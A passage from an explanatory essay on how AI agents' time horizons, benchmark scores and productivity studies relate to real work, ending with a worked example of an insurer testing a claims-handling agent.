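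Someone who needs more than even odds has to plan for much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. The table applies that ratio to a 27-hour horizon and compares it with the constant failure rate that Ord proposed:

| Success rate needed | Horizon with METR's kind of curve | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
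|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 2 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |

The lower rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

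On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can identify the tasks GPT-5 always solves can rely on it for those.

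Long horizons are also hard to measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It introduced harder ones later.

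### Other kinds of work

METR cautions that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of anyone's job. The people it timed were skilled but new to the task, like freelancers or recent recruits. An employee who knows the project may need far less time, perhaps half an hour for a task that METR counts as two hours long.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If the longest horizon for software were 27 hours, a gap of that size would mean a horizon of 16 to 40 minutes for screen work. The gap may have changed since 2025, but METR still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

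Agents also did much worse on "messier" tasks in the original study. METR's November 2026 update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on hard-to-score tasks is improving too, but a time horizon based on checkable tasks doesn't measure how far models still fall short on them.

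### Whether AI makes developers faster

An agent's success rate doesn't measure how much time people save by using it. In 2025, METR measured this in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

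Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%, so a company that surveyed them would have recorded a gain.

A capable agent can slow an expert down because someone has to brief it and check its work. Suppose this takes c minutes, the task takes T minutes by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the developer starts again after a failure. The average time with the agent is then

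c + (1 − p)T

With c = 30 and p = 0.5, a task that would take a newcomer two hours takes 90 minutes on average with the agent, which saves half an hour. A developer who knows the code well enough to do the same task in 40 minutes would take 50 minutes on average with the agent, so the same success rate makes that developer slower.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so the trial likely underestimates the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% from these data, and 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to help substantially.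 The highest estimate for an individual developer was 25%, which is probably too high because it is the largest of many noisy estimates.

A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more on that task, but the pilot tested only one task, and a program's running time is very easy to measure.

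### Whether the work is good enough to use

Code can pass every automatic test and still be unsuitable for a project because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or handles only the cases in the tests. In a 2025 METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready for the projects to accept without changes.

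That sample is small and the model is old. FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, tests newer models against criteria that the maintainers of open-source projects helped write. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A solution gets nothing if it fails an essential criterion and can get partial credit otherwise, so these scores are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would accept. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, which had smaller tasks and less strict criteria, so changing the tasks and criteria can move the same model's score by about nine points.

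*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

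This is the clearest evidence that models are improving quickly at work that no program can score. However, a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with a finished product, while an employee often has to work out what the project should be.

Two studies of less well-defined work had worse results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the six included the two models ranked highest on Epoch's own capabilities index. A model that falls short of this high standard may still save an employee time.

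AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the other study, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They then kept to unpromising approaches and spent less than half of their budgets. The study can't establish a failure rate, because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts. But it revealed weaknesses that a fixed, checkable task would rarely expose, such as giving up on a good idea too early.

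### Records from inside AI companies

OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers actually gave to agents. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports. The rates differed widely by kind of work. The table adds three broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

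| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

Success rates range from 25% to 79%, even though all of this work takes place in one company and much of it uses the same tools. An average for "AI research" would poorly predict the success rate for any one of these jobs.

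OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Such changes could raise the success rate if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, or lower it if they come to trust agents with harder work.

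### How far tests run ahead of work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from these records that tests greatly overstate what models can do at work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

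Part of this gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's times are for people new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect experts' times, that difference alone could reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam is still right about the practical consequence, because a company that reads "five hours" as five hours of its own experts' work will expect far too much.

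The opposite view is that performance in real work lags behind performance on tests by only a short time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, or a year and a half. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index supports this view, and so do some of OpenAI's figures. In October its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%).

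But the lag is that short only if performance at work improves as fast as performance on tests. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

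These findings are compatible, because agents can quickly get better at long tasks they used to fail while still making mistakes on short ones. An agent that succeeds on 40% of long projects can already be valuable if someone checks the work anyway, and in that case the lag may well be short. For work that nobody checks, the 80% horizon or an even stricter one matters more, and the evidence there favours Naam.

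### Predicting one deployment

These general figures cannot replace a test on the work itself. Suppose a travel insurer is considering an agent that decides claims. The insurer receives 1,000 claims a month, of which 700 are routine, such as lost luggage, and 300 are complicated, such as hospital bills.

The insurer draws 60 claims of each kind at random from last year's files. The agent decides each one three times, with the same model, scaffold and automatic checks that it would use in the job, and experienced staff judge the results:

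| Kind of claim | Right all three times | Mixed results | Wrong all three times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 54 | 6 | 0 | 95% |
| Complicated | 36 | 12 | 12 | 70% |

(The claims with mixed results came out right half the time on average.) Weighted by the number of claims, the predicted accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%. That average is of little use for the decision, because mistakes on complicated claims cost far more:

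| Kind of claim | Cost of staff time per claim | Average cost of a mistake | Expected cost of the agent's mistakes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | $20 | $60 | 5% × $60 = $3 |
| Complicated | $100 | $1,000 | 30% × $1,000 = $300 |

On these figures, the agent should handle routine claims and leave complicated ones to staff. Running the agent more than once on each complicated claim and passing those with mixed results to staff wouldn't solve the problem, since 12 of the remaining 48 would still be wrong. That 25% error rate is well above the 10% at which the agent would break even.

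The insurer then runs a small trial with 200 new routine claims. It randomly assigns half to staff as usual and half to the agent, and an employee checks each of the agent's decisions before any money goes out. The agent gets only 84 of its 100 claims right, and such a large drop from 95% is unlikely to be due to chance. The employees find that most of the errors involve documents that had not yet arrived. Last year's files contained everything the customers eventually sent, so the test didn't include the incomplete claims that make the real job difficult.

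The insurer can now correct its estimate. If it counts the earlier test as worth m claims, the combined accuracy is

(0.95m + 84) / (m + 100)

Counting all 60 test claims at full weight gives 88%, and giving them the weight of 20 gives 86%. The lower weight is more sensible because the trial showed that old files differ materially from new claims.

One of the 16 mistakes would also have sent $3,000 to the wrong person. If the other 15 cost $60 each, unchecked mistakes would cost (15 × $60 + $3,000) / 100 = $39 per claim, almost twice the $20 of staff time that the agent saves. With only one such case, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The insurer can act without knowing the precise rate by adding a program that compares the recipient's name with the policy and blocks the payment if they don't match.

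With that program in place, the remaining mistakes would cost about $9 per claim. In the trial, an employee needed 20 minutes to handle a claim alone, which costs $20 at $1 a minute, so letting the agent work unchecked would save $11. Checking and correcting the agent's decision took an employee 8 minutes, so keeping the human check would save $12. The insurer should therefore keep the check for now and teach the agent to ask for missing documents. Because that changes the system, the insurer has to run another trial before relying on the new accuracy, and it should do the same when it changes the model or the scaffold.
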